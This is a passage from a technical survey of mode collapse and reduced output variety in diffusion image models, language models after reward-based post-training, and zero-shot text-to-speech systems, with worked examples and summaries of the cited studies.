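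Suppose x is 0.2, the noise level is close to zero, and the four shifts σεₘ are −0.55, −0.15, +0.20 and +0.45. The shifted values are −0.35, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.65. Their nearest training points are −1, +1, +1 and +1, which average 0.5, so x moves towards 0.5. At 0.5, one shifted value is still negative, so the prediction remains 0.5 and generation ends there. With the exact denoiser, it would have ended at 1.

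Scarvelis and colleagues prove that, as the steps become very small, the outputs approach averages of M training examples, which may include repeats. Groups of examples that lie close together get more weight. They tested the effect of σ on 500 training points in a checkerboard pattern. A little smoothing brought the outputs closer to a large fresh sample than the training points were. With more smoothing, the outputs spread over the whole area between the training points, and their match to the fresh sample quickly got worse.

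An average of images looks more realistic when the images line up well. On well-aligned butterfly photographs of 128 × 128 pixels, the method scored about as well as a diffusion model trained for more than five hours on a graphics processor, but produced butterflies with softer details. Averages of face photographs usually do not look like faces, so the researchers averaged the codes of an autoencoder instead of the pixels, and discarded any output identical to a training code. The resulting faces were plausible and varied, but the researchers acknowledge that the best trained models produce better images. Smoothing alone therefore cannot explain how those models work.

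Learning the training data more accurately does not by itself make a model's outputs novel. *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model* (Li, Chen and Li, 2024) proves that with enough training examples, the exact denoiser for those examples comes as close as desired, on average, to the denoiser for the true distribution. The distribution of its outputs is then also close to the true one. Yet if generation stops just before the noise reaches zero, each output is a training example with a little random noise added. On CIFAR-10, the outputs were slightly degraded copies of training images.

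The two clusters show how both results can hold. A program that stores a million training numbers, picks one at random and adds a tiny amount of noise would produce a nearly perfect histogram, but each output would be a slightly altered copy of a stored number. For images, the theorem needs a data set whose size grows exponentially with the number of pixel values, and no real data set comes close. The theorem still shows that a small mismatch between distributions is not evidence that a model's outputs are new.

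### Outputs between clusters

Smoothing can also average examples from different clusters. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* that trained networks sometimes do this, and called it *mode interpolation*. It is mode averaging in a small share of the outputs.

Researchers trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, and drew 100 million outputs. Some fell in the gaps between the curves, where the true distribution has almost no probability. When they moved the third curve from 3 to 4, far fewer outputs fell between the second and third curves than between the first and second. More training data and more generation steps also reduced the number of stray outputs. With 25 clusters in a square grid, stray outputs appeared only between nearest neighbours.

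The researchers knew the true distribution, so they could also generate samples with its exact denoiser. None of these samples fell in the gaps, which suggests that the network's smoothing produced the ones that did.

The next test used small black-and-white images divided into three columns. The first column contained a triangle half the time, the second a square and the third a pentagon, so no training image contained two of the same shape, but about 5% of the generated images did. These shapes were complete, not the faint overlays that averaging pixels would produce. Aithal and colleagues found that images with two squares lay between two groups of ordinary images in the network's internal representation, and concluded that the blending happens there. That evidence is weaker than the cluster experiments, because it comes from a two-dimensional map made with a method that can distort distances.

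They then trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. Some of the generated hands were missing fingers, and others had as many as eight. Two common explanations for bad hands, that objects often hide them in photographs and that they take up only a small part of the picture, don't apply to these data.

### Detecting the faulty outputs

An input between two clusters lies on the steep part of the learned denoiser, where a small movement changes the prediction a lot. Aithal and colleagues therefore recorded the predicted final image x̂ₜ at each of n successive steps and computed the variance of these predictions:

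(1/n) · Σ (x̂ₜ − x̄)²

where x̄ is their average. A high value suggests a faulty output, and a threshold on it works as a filter.

| Data | Faulty outputs removed | Good outputs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three clusters of numbers | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

Among 1,000 shape images, about 50 would be faulty. The filter would remove about 48 of these along with about 48 good ones, reducing the share of faulty images from 5% to about 0.3%. The results for hands are less certain because they come from only about 130 images, which the researchers labelled themselves. They also chose the range of steps separately for the synthetic data sets, using the last 15 steps for the three clusters but a much earlier part of generation for the shapes. A developer would therefore have to calibrate the filter for each new model.

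### Assembling an image from patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain blends by a restriction on what each pixel's prediction can use. In a convolutional network, a pixel's prediction depends only on a patch around it, and the rule is the same at every position. Kamb and Ganguli calculated the best denoiser under these two restrictions. Apart from a rescaling, the prediction for pixel p is

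D(x, s)ₚ = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ  with wⱼ proportional to exp(−‖xₚ − yⱼ‖² / 2s²)

The sum runs over all patches yⱼ from all training images, cⱼ is the centre pixel of patch yⱼ, and xₚ is the noisy patch around p. This is the exact denoiser's formula with whole images replaced by patches. Because each pixel has its own weights, distant parts of the picture can end up matching patches from different training images. The researchers prove that each pixel of a finished image equals the centre pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. They call such an image a *patch mosaic*.

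Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. Every generated pixel must have the same colour as most of the nine pixels in its patch. A single black pixel on white fails, because the other eight pixels in its patch are white. A vertical stripe two pixels wide passes, because six of the nine pixels in each stripe pixel's patch match its colour. An image 32 pixels wide whose left and right edges join can have about 4.9 million permitted patterns of vertical stripes alone. The exact denoiser could produce only the two training images.

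To test the formula, Kamb and Ganguli started it from the same noise as trained networks and compared the finished images pixel by pixel. They fitted only the patch size, which shrinks to 3 × 3 pixels as the noise falls. The table gives the median r² over 100 images. An r² of 1 means the two images match perfectly apart from overall brightness and contrast.

| Network and data | Patch formula | Exact denoiser (copies) |
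|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Convolutional, clothing | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Convolutional, faces | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| With attention, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The formula predicts individual images, which is a much stricter test than matching overall statistics. The exact denoiser produces copies of training images, so its scores show how much agreement such copies give by chance. For clothing, where the items have similar outlines, that score is already 0.68. The formula fits clearly less well for the network with *attention*, a mechanism that lets distant parts of an image influence each other. That network's outputs often looked like the formula's mosaic reworked into a coherent object. Since many image generators use attention, the theory only partly describes them.

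The patch formula also reproduced trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Late in generation, each pixel's patch is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image can develop into a leg without information about legs elsewhere. This could explain the hands with extra fingers, which Aithal and colleagues attribute to smoothing. A rule that ignores position could also put a square in the wrong column. Neither study distinguishes between the two explanations.

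Small regions cannot fully explain the images these models produce. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained variants of one convolutional network on the same 1,000 face photographs and generated images from the same noise. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times before enlarging it again, produced plausible new faces. With four such stages, which let each pixel depend on a larger region, the network produced mostly copies, and with two it produced distorted faces. These results fit the patch account, but a version with fewer channels, and so less capacity, produced blurred faces even though each pixel depended on a region of the same size as in the standard version. Levine and Weiss conclude that new images look realistic only when the network's restrictions happen to suit the data.

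### When a blend counts as a new sample

In the first section's example, the midpoint of the training numbers 0.93 and 1.08 could pass for a new sample, and it copies neither number. Someone could still object that it only mixes the two.

One reply is that everything new recombines existing parts, as a new sentence uses old words. Kamb and Ganguli take this view, describing patch mosaics as a form of creativity because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the size of the image. On this view, the model needs to have learned parts that are common to the whole distribution. If it has, a model trained on other examples from the same source should produce nearly the same outputs. Scarvelis and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, which found that with enough training images, a model learns a distribution that hardly depends on which images were used.

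The opposing view is that the output is a collage. Kamb and Ganguli's formula can generate images from stored patches without any training, and one would expect errors like the third trouser leg from joining pieces without an overall plan. If so, each region should be traceable to its source, and removing that source should change the result. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) builds on the same kind of formula to trace generated images by comparing their patches with training patches.

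Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested how a generated image changes when one training image is removed. Retraining a model without each image in turn would take too much computation, so they trained many small models on different subsets of the data and averaged their predictions. To remove an image, they dropped every model that had trained on it. They chose the subsets so that the remaining models had, between them, still trained on every other image. They then generated again from the same noise and recorded the largest change that any single removal caused.

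Across 24 such systems, trained on 256 to 162,770 images, the largest change from removing one training image shrank as the training set grew. The same trend held when the researchers removed all pictures of one person or all works by one artist. In a system trained on 1,336 artworks, one output most resembled a painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing Campin's works changed it substantially. In a system trained on 50,000, another output most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works left it largely unchanged. Of 3,731 generated digits with only black and white pixels, 14 did not change, whichever training image the researchers removed.

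Removing one image should matter less in a larger dataset because the image is a smaller share of the data. To test whether this explained the smaller effect, Dai and Gifford divided the handwritten digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, which kept the removed share fixed as the dataset grew. The changes still shrank with more data. A small-scale test with fully retrained models showed the same trend.

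These results are evidence against the idea that outputs are collages of identifiable pieces, but they are compatible with the patch formula. If thousands of photographs contain nearly the same patch of blue sky, removing one of them leaves many others that can supply it. Dai and Gifford suggest a similar explanation, that large data sets repeat the features that matter. They also removed only one image, person or artist at a time, so an output could still depend heavily on a larger group, and a few outputs may still be copies. If repetition is the reason, removing near-duplicates from the training data could make outputs easier to trace to particular images, even though it usually reduces copying.

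## Language models that keep giving the same answer

A language model cannot produce the equivalent of a blurred image, because no word lies halfway between "river" and "thief". It can still show mode collapse. For example, a chatbot asked the same question fifty times may give nearly the same answer each time.

### How a language model picks a word

A language model is an autoregressive network that works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token on the list. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. After "Time is a", for example, the network might give "river" 50%, "thief" 25%, "healer" 17%, "canvas" 5% and all other tokens 3% combined.

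Language models, like WaveNet, avoid averaging because each draw picks one option and the next prediction builds on it, so "thief" leads to "that steals" and "river" to "that flows". The first and longest stage of training, *pretraining*, uses maximum likelihood on a huge collection of text. Maximum likelihood penalizes missing modes, so a pretrained model gives probability to many options.

Before each draw, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, "river" is twice as likely as "thief" at T = 1, about 1.4 times as likely at T = 2, and four times as likely at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the program always takes the most likely word.

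### Why the most probable text is poor text

Programs can also search for the most probable text as a whole. Beam search, for example, extends several candidate texts at once and keeps those with the highest total probability. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman and colleagues reported that such methods produce text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop, even with models that do well on other language tasks.

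The most probable text is bland because it is not typical of what people write. Suppose that at each of 20 points in a story, writers use the obvious word 60% of the time. An ordinary story then has about eight less obvious words, and only one story in 27,000 has none. The story with none is still the most probable single story, just as silence is the most probable recording of white noise.

Loops probably arise because a phrase becomes more likely to occur again after it has occurred several times. Once repeating the phrase is the most likely continuation, a program that always picks the most likely word cannot leave the loop. If the program instead draws words at random according to their probabilities, and the phrase has a 60% chance of repeating each time, only 0.6% of texts would repeat it ten more times.

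Purely random draws sometimes pick words that don't fit. If 1% of draws did this, 87% of 200-word texts would contain at least one such word. Holtzman and colleagues found that a model's probabilities for its least likely words are unreliable, and proposed *nucleus sampling*. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) defines the nucleus as the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen limit. With a limit of 90%, the nucleus in the example is "river", "thief" and "healer", which together have 92%. The program drops all other words and rescales these three to 54%, 27% and 18%.

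*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason why this works. It proved that discarding tokens below a suitable probability can guarantee that every remaining token is a possible continuation in the true distribution.

### How rewards narrow the choice

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, usually in stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns from questions paired with good answers. In preference training, it learns from answers that people or other models have ranked. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those with a high reward more probable. The reward can come from an automatic check, such as verifying a calculation, or from a *reward model*, a network trained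 to predict which answers people like.

If reward were the only goal, the best model would always give the single highest-scoring answer, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model and maximise

E[r(y)] − b · KL(q ‖ p)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, p is the original model's distribution, q is the new model's, and b sets how closely the new model must stay to the original. The best possible q is

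q*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write r as b · ln exp(r/b) and collect the logarithms. The objective becomes b · ln Z − b · KL(q ‖ q*), which is highest when q equals q*.

With two equally likely answers and rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the first answer becomes exp(0.1/b) times as likely as the second.

| b | Ratio of first to second | Share of the first answer |
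|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) showed in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, at common settings of b, the target q* is concentrated on one kind of answer, so a model that matched it perfectly would still have collapsed. Training also minimises a reverse KL divergence, which can drop modes, but they showed that this is not the main problem. Developers now train speech synthesisers on rewards too, which can make their delivery less varied.

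Equal rewards do not restore variety either. If the original model gives two correct answers 90% and 10% of the time, and both earn a reward of 1, the ratio stays at nine to one whatever b is. GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus for good answers that the original model rarely gives. With b = 0.02, adding 0.02 · ln 9, or about 0.044, to the rarer answer's reward would make the two equally likely. In their experiments on language models and a model that designs molecules, the bonus increased variety without lowering quality.

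Real networks may be unable to reach q*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that in this case, when b is small, a narrow model that is always right can score higher than a varied one that is occasionally wrong. For example, suppose the varied model is right 98% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.1 from the original model, while the narrow one is always right and has a divergence of 5. The narrow model then scores higher whenever b is below about 0.004.

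### Raters who like the familiar

Small differences in reward have a large effect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that one source of these differences is that people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text. They model the reward as the true quality of an answer plus a · ln p(y), so of two equally good answers, the one with the higher probability under the original model gets the higher reward. Putting this into the formula for q* raises the original probabilities to the power 1 + a/b. If two equally good answers start at 60% and 40%, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.02, the power is 6 and the first answer rises to 92%.

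To test for this bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. Both answers in a pair were to the same question and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, and the estimate of a was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities. These estimates use the average log-probability per token, not that of the whole answer, so they show the direction of the effect but can't be put directly into the formula. Raters may also prefer familiar wording because it is easier to follow, which a correctness score would miss.

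### The Artificial Hivemind study

In *Artificial Hivemind* (NeurIPS 2025, revised October 2026), Jiang, Chai and colleagues measured how similar the answers of real chatbots are. From a log of real conversations, they collected 26,070 questions with many acceptable answers, such as requests for a slogan or a story. They had more than 70 models answer 100 of these 50 times each, at a temperature of 1 with nucleus sampling at 90%, and compared embeddings of the answers. A similarity near 1 means almost the same meaning, and answers to unrelated questions scored 0.1 to 0.2.

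For the 25 models the paper covers in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same question was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

The researchers also raised the temperature to 2.0 and, to keep the text coherent, excluded any word less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. The share above 0.8 fell only to 61%. Because they changed both settings together, the result doesn't show the effect of either alone.

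They also found that reward models agree less well with people on answers that people rate about equally. Reward models give such answers slightly different scores, and when b is small, the formula turns these differences into a strong preference for one answer.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, criticised the comparison with unrelated questions because any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and a style. They instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. They conclude that the effect is real but smaller than it looks, since the original study's answers exceed 0.8 two to three times as often. This ratio is rough because the 61% seems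 to be the share of questions whose average similarity exceeds 0.8, not the share of individual pairs.

They also dispute the study's best-known example, that metaphors for time fall into two groups, rivers and weavers. In 2,150 metaphors that the original researchers supplied, a river appeared in 90% and weaving in only 3%, with many other rare images making up the rest. Rivers are also a very old human metaphor for time, and neither study measured how often people would choose one.

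*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measures repetition without embeddings, by asking 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each. When the models were told to name a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". When they were told to pick any word, 46% were "serendipity". For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models with the first answers of American students in a survey from around 2004. The models' top answer had a larger share than the students' in 18 of them, averaging 69% against 36%. The tasks differ, because the students listed as many examples as they could, but the gap is large. Only 31% of the students named an oak first.

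### Are newer models less varied?

In a Duke University study, *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) looked for a trend over time across 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. All but one of the models answered the 100 Hivemind questions once, and all 68 listed unusual uses for ten everyday objects. The researchers divided the releases into nine periods and measured the average distance between answers from different providers' models within each period. The distance is 1 minus the similarity, so a smaller distance means more similar answers.

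For unusual uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. For the Hivemind questions it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each provider, and the trend was downward every time.

The evidence for a decline in the variety of ideas is weaker than this consistency suggests. The study collected only one answer per question, so it cannot show whether individual models repeat themselves more. It also turned each list of uses into a single embedding, so the embeddings of models that adopted the same list format could move closer together even if their ideas did not. In a pilot for the one-word study, one model looked unusual on an embedding measure mainly because of the length and formatting of its answers.

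Parikh compared words exactly and found no general trend from older to newer models. Across 58 models from six providers, newer models gave slightly more conventional answers, but when he compared only models of similar size, the correlation with release order shrank from −0.27 to −0.12, which could easily be chance. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, while several recent Claude models became less so. On factual claims, *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* found newer models more varied than older ones, though still less varied than a web search.

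The evidence comparing models with people is firmer. In Wenger and Kenett's *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), commercial models took three standard creativity tests, and their answers were more alike than people's, according to Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*.

### Pretraining or post-training?

Post-training reduces variety, but some of the sameness may already be in the pretrained model. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a pretrained model on 950 general questions and answers plus 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught only the form "X is a Y" and covered none of the five test topics. The model still favoured one image for four of those topics.

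The researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the added metaphor was the model's existing favourite, its share rose to between 48% and 92%. When it was about food, as in "time is a sandwich", the model did not adopt it and still compared time to a river in 48% of cases. The model adopted a food metaphor only when the data contained five to seven copies of it. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies existing tendencies but hardly creates new ones.

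Parikh's tests of open models support this. The pretrained versions already ranked the most popular of a category's common answers first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. For one model with 32 billion parameters, the most popular answer made up 23% of answers after pretraining, 54% after supervised fine-tuning and 57% after all training stages. Part of the rise from 23% to 54% reflects the model learning to answer the question at all.

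Preference training had a larger effect on poems. Zhang and colleagues measured variety as 100% minus the average similarity and found 45.4% for a pretrained model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 related models on 15 tasks and found that the same training steps reduced variety by different amounts, depending on the data.

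Word frequency does not fully explain the models' favourite answers. In Parikh's study, the top answer was the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of 96 categories. If the models had chosen among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have averaged a 12% share, but it averaged 63%.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining, called *verbalized sampling*. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for, say, five, with the probability of each. The researchers argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, while a model asked for a distribution writes out a range closer to what it learned in pretraining. Users can also ask for answers with a probability below 10%, which increases variety further.

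Across poems, stories and jokes, this raised measured variety 1.6 to 2.1 times over asking for one answer at a time. On the poem test, the post-trained model recovered 67% of the pretrained model's variety, compared with 24% when asked directly. The researchers also had 30 people per task rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
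|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, most of the gain came from asking for five at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of them when asked to list up to 100 answers, and 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%.

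The method also lowers quality somewhat, especially in smaller models, and lowers it further if the model has to write too many answers at once. The quality scores for the creative tasks come from another language model. Someone who needs only one joke still has to generate five.

Rewording the request also helps. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, and in one version told them to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Among the answers their labelling program could classify, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not measure quality. Asking for something unusual can also lead models to repeat a different answer. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but 44% of the answers were "durian".

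Changing the model's weights is another option, though it requires access to them. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested this on a task in which models name words as unrelated as possible. Before the change, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output on average, and the change lowered this share by 10.2 percentage points.

### When one good answer is enough

Most people ask a question once, so they don't see how similar the model's other answers would be. Variety also has little value when they want a translation, a correct calculation or working code. According to *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, searching for the most probable text is acceptable when a task has many constraints. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that too much variety gives random, unhelpful answers.

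Even for tasks with a right answer, whether a narrow or a varied model is better depends on how many attempts the user can check. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *The Choice of Divergence* that reinforcement learning often makes a model more accurate on the first try but less likely to succeed at least once in several tries. Suppose a narrow model always solves six problems out of ten and never the other four, while a varied model has a 40% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. The narrow model solves more problems on a single try, 60% against 40%, but after ten tries it is still at 60%, while the varied model has solved about 99%.

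Developers often need a model to give varied answers, because reinforcement learning relies on the model finding better answers among many attempts. *PRISM* (2026) argues that once all attempts resemble one another, the rewards provide little new information and improvement stalls. Its method trains the model to produce several different correct solutions on demand, which kept attempts at mathematics and coding problems varied during later training.

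## Text-to-speech systems that lose their variation

Many recent speech systems can read any text in a new speaker's voice, given a few seconds of that person's speech. Researchers call this *zero-shot* text-to-speech, or voice cloning. The text and the recording do not determine the pitch, timing and stress, so many readings are correct. To find out how many of these a system produces, researchers generate the same sentence several times, changing only the *random seed*, the number that controls the program's random draws.

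Three kinds of system are common:

- Autoregressive systems generate speech tokens, which are codes for short slices of sound, one at a time, and stop when they draw an end token.
- Flow-matching systems turn noise into a whole utterance in steps, much as diffusion models do.
- Masked systems start with a row of blanks and fill in the tokens over several rounds of random draws.

### Measuring variety with an edit distance

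Yang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Prosody Diversity in Zero-Shot TTS*, collected 1,000 readings from seven open systems, in groups of five that differed only in the random seed. They kept a group only if all five readings matched the text word for word. Twenty graduate students then compared every pair of readings within each group and rated how much the pitch, rhythm and stress differed, from 1 (almost identical) to 5 (clearly different). This gave 2,000 ratings, ten per group.

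The researchers looked for an automatic measure that agrees with these ratings. Theirs takes four steps:

1. Cut the silence from the start and end of both readings.
2. Run each reading through HuBERT, a network that has learned from unlabelled speech and outputs a list of numbers for each short slice of sound.
3. Sort these lists into 50 clusters and replace each slice with the number of its cluster.
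4. Count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence of cluster numbers into the other.

Suppose two readings of a word give 7 7 7 12 12 30 and 7 7 12 12 12 30 30. Replacing the third 7 with 12 and adding a 30 at the end turns the first into the second, so the distance is 2. Both readings contain the same sounds in the same order, so the distance comes entirely from their timing.

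The distance had a correlation of 0.77 with the listeners' ratings, compared with 0.66 for a measure of differences in the spectrum and 0.30 for a standard pitch measure, which lines up two readings in time and compares their pitch curves. The 0.77 is probably a little high, because the researchers picked the HuBERT layer and the number of clusters that agreed best with the same ratings. Other choices gave about 0.7. The raters also saw the waveforms, which make differences in timing easy to spot.

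The ratings were comparable only within a group, so Yang and colleagues calculated each correlation among readings of one sentence by one system. These correlations support using the distance to tell which pair of readings differs more. The researchers next used the distance to rank different systems, but the correlations do not directly test whether that ranking would match listeners' judgments.

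### Which systems vary most

The table gives the average distance on two sets of sentences, LibriSpeech (audiobooks) and Seed-TTS (read speech from volunteers). Longer sentences allow more edits, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| System | Type | Distance, LibriSpeech | Distance, Seed-TTS | Pitch difference, LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskGCT | Masked | 139.8 | 80.4 | 0.28 |
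| CosyVoice 2 | Autoregressive | 134.3 | 88.0 | 0.30 |
| XTTS-v2 | Autoregressive | 127.8 | 93.2 | 0.31 |
| CosyVoice | Autoregressive | 120.6 | 75.7 | 0.27 |
| ZipVoice | Flow matching | 114.5 | 58.6 | 0.29 |
| E2 TTS | Flow matching | 84.9 | 52.4 | 0.27 |
| F5-TTS | Flow matching | 79.6 | 49.0 | 0.26 |

The flow-matching systems come last on both sets. The amount of training data does not explain this, since MaskGCT was trained on the same 100,000 hours of speech as the three flow-matching systems, and XTTS-v2 on only about 27,000. The systems differ little in pitch variation, and ZipVoice varies slightly more than CosyVoice and MaskGCT. The pitch measure is a weak guide to what listeners notice, but the pattern suggests that the flow-matching systems mainly lack variety in timing.

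### Do flow-matching systems drift to the mean?

Yang and colleagues instead argue that flow-matching systems collapse towards the mean of many possible readings because they learn by regression and have to infer which sounds belong to which part of the text.

In flow matching, the training program mixes noise x₀ with real speech x₁:

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (pure speech). The network receives x_t and t, and is trained with squared error to predict the direction from noise to speech, x₁ − x₀. Paths between many pairs of noise and speech pass through the same point, so the best prediction there is the average of their directions.

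A text-to-speech model that predicts an average direction at each step still ends at one specific reading if it takes many small steps, just as a diffusion model does to produce a sharp image. A single full step from pure noise would end at the mean of the data.

Lipman, Chen and colleagues proved in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022) that the averaged directions carry the noise distribution to the full data distribution. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) also explains this result. The theorem assumes that the network has learned the averaged directions exactly, and generation must take small enough steps to follow them. A real system may not meet both conditions, so its output may drift somewhat toward the mean. But training with squared error on directions is not enough by itself to cause this drift. In *Comparing normalizing flows and diffusion models for prosody and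 acoustic modelling* (2023), researchers at Amazon used diffusion models to remedy flat prosody.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ReaFlow-TTS*, address the same concern as Yang and colleagues. They give the network an extra list of random numbers that stays fixed while it generates an utterance, so that it can average over fewer readings at each step. Thirty listeners rated the system's naturalness at 3.91 out of 5, against 3.72 for F5-TTS. For one short sentence, the researchers combined three such lists with nine noise samples. The lists ranked in the same order by median pitch with every noise sample, so the extra numbers control the delivery. The experiment did not compare the system's variety with that of F5-TTS, so it does not show whether averaged directions had made F5-TTS less varied.

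A simpler explanation is that some systems fix the length of the speech in advance. *EmphTTS* (Li, Rech and colleagues, 2026) describes how E2 TTS and F5-TTS calculate this length from the speaking rate in the recording. If a three-second recording contains 45 characters, a new sentence of 60 characters lasts four seconds, whatever the seed. The length of an autoregressive system's output can vary slightly each time.

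Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by giving the five readings in a group different durations, from 0.8 to 1.2 times the usual one. The distance for F5-TTS on LibriSpeech rose by 26.7%, to 100.9, and that for MaskGCT rose by 13.8%. F5-TTS still trailed the autoregressive systems, and the researchers concluded that its design has inherent limits. However, changing the total length adjusts the overall pace without directly determining which word the speaker lingers on or where a pause falls.

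*Rhythm-TTS* (Huynh-Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) draws a duration for every phoneme, and a possible pause after it, before generating the sound. Over three runs of each sentence, the average edit distance was 112.2, compared with 41.8 for the same system with the timing held fixed. The word error rate stayed at 4%. The networks that draw the durations and pauses are themselves flow-matching models trained with squared error, so these results are good evidence that flow matching can produce varied timing. Replacing the drawn durations with their predicted means lowered an automatic naturalness score from 3.87 to 2.98.

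The same study found that the edit distance is flawed because misread words also increase it. The autoregressive system VALL-E had the highest distance, 227.5, but got 19% of its words wrong. Autoregressive generation does not guarantee variety. Spark-TTS is also autoregressive, but its distance was almost exactly zero, so its three runs must have been nearly identical.

### Comparison with human readers

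These scores do not show how much variety is enough. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Speech Synthesizers Can Learn from Multiple Teachers*, compared systems with human speakers. They gathered sentences that one speaker had recorded more than once, and had each system read the same sentences three times. They then calculated the average distance between embeddings of the readings, multiplied by 10,000. Human readings scored 46.7 and the systems scored 10.4 to 23.9. Some of the gap may come from differences in recording conditions between a person's sessions, and the researchers tested only fairly small systems that they had trained themselves.

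MELLE, an autoregressive system that draws each spectrogram column from a bell curve, had the lowest score. Its training pulls the curve's width towards the same constant for every column. Zhang and colleagues built BELLE, a version that predicts the width from the text and the preceding sound, and the score rose from 10.4 to 17.3 on the same data. When trained on seven readings of each text, one by a person and six by other synthesisers, BELLE scored 20.3 on a similar amount of data and 23.9 on a much larger set.

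*Beyond Controllability* (2026) found that systems that invent a voice from a written description also produce a narrower range of voices than real speakers have. This was true of every system tested. Changing the temperature or the strength of guidance in three of the systems did not close the gap, even at the settings that produced the most varied voices.

### Rewarding intelligibility

Developers increasingly tune finished speech systems on preferences or rewards. One common method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), trains on pairs of outputs in which one is better. It raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. Yang and colleagues compared two systems before and after other researchers had tuned them in this way for intelligibility.

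| System | Distance before | Distance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2, LibriSpeech | 134.3 | 109.1 | −18.8% |
| CosyVoice 2, Seed-TTS | 88.0 | 71.6 | −18.6% |
| MaskGCT, LibriSpeech | 139.8 | 135.8 | −2.9% |
| MaskGCT, Seed-TTS | 80.4 | 77.8 | −3.2% |

Part of the fall in distance may come from greater accuracy, since tuning for intelligibility should also remove misread words, which increase the distance. The two systems also needed different versions of DPO, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the DPO version from that of the system.

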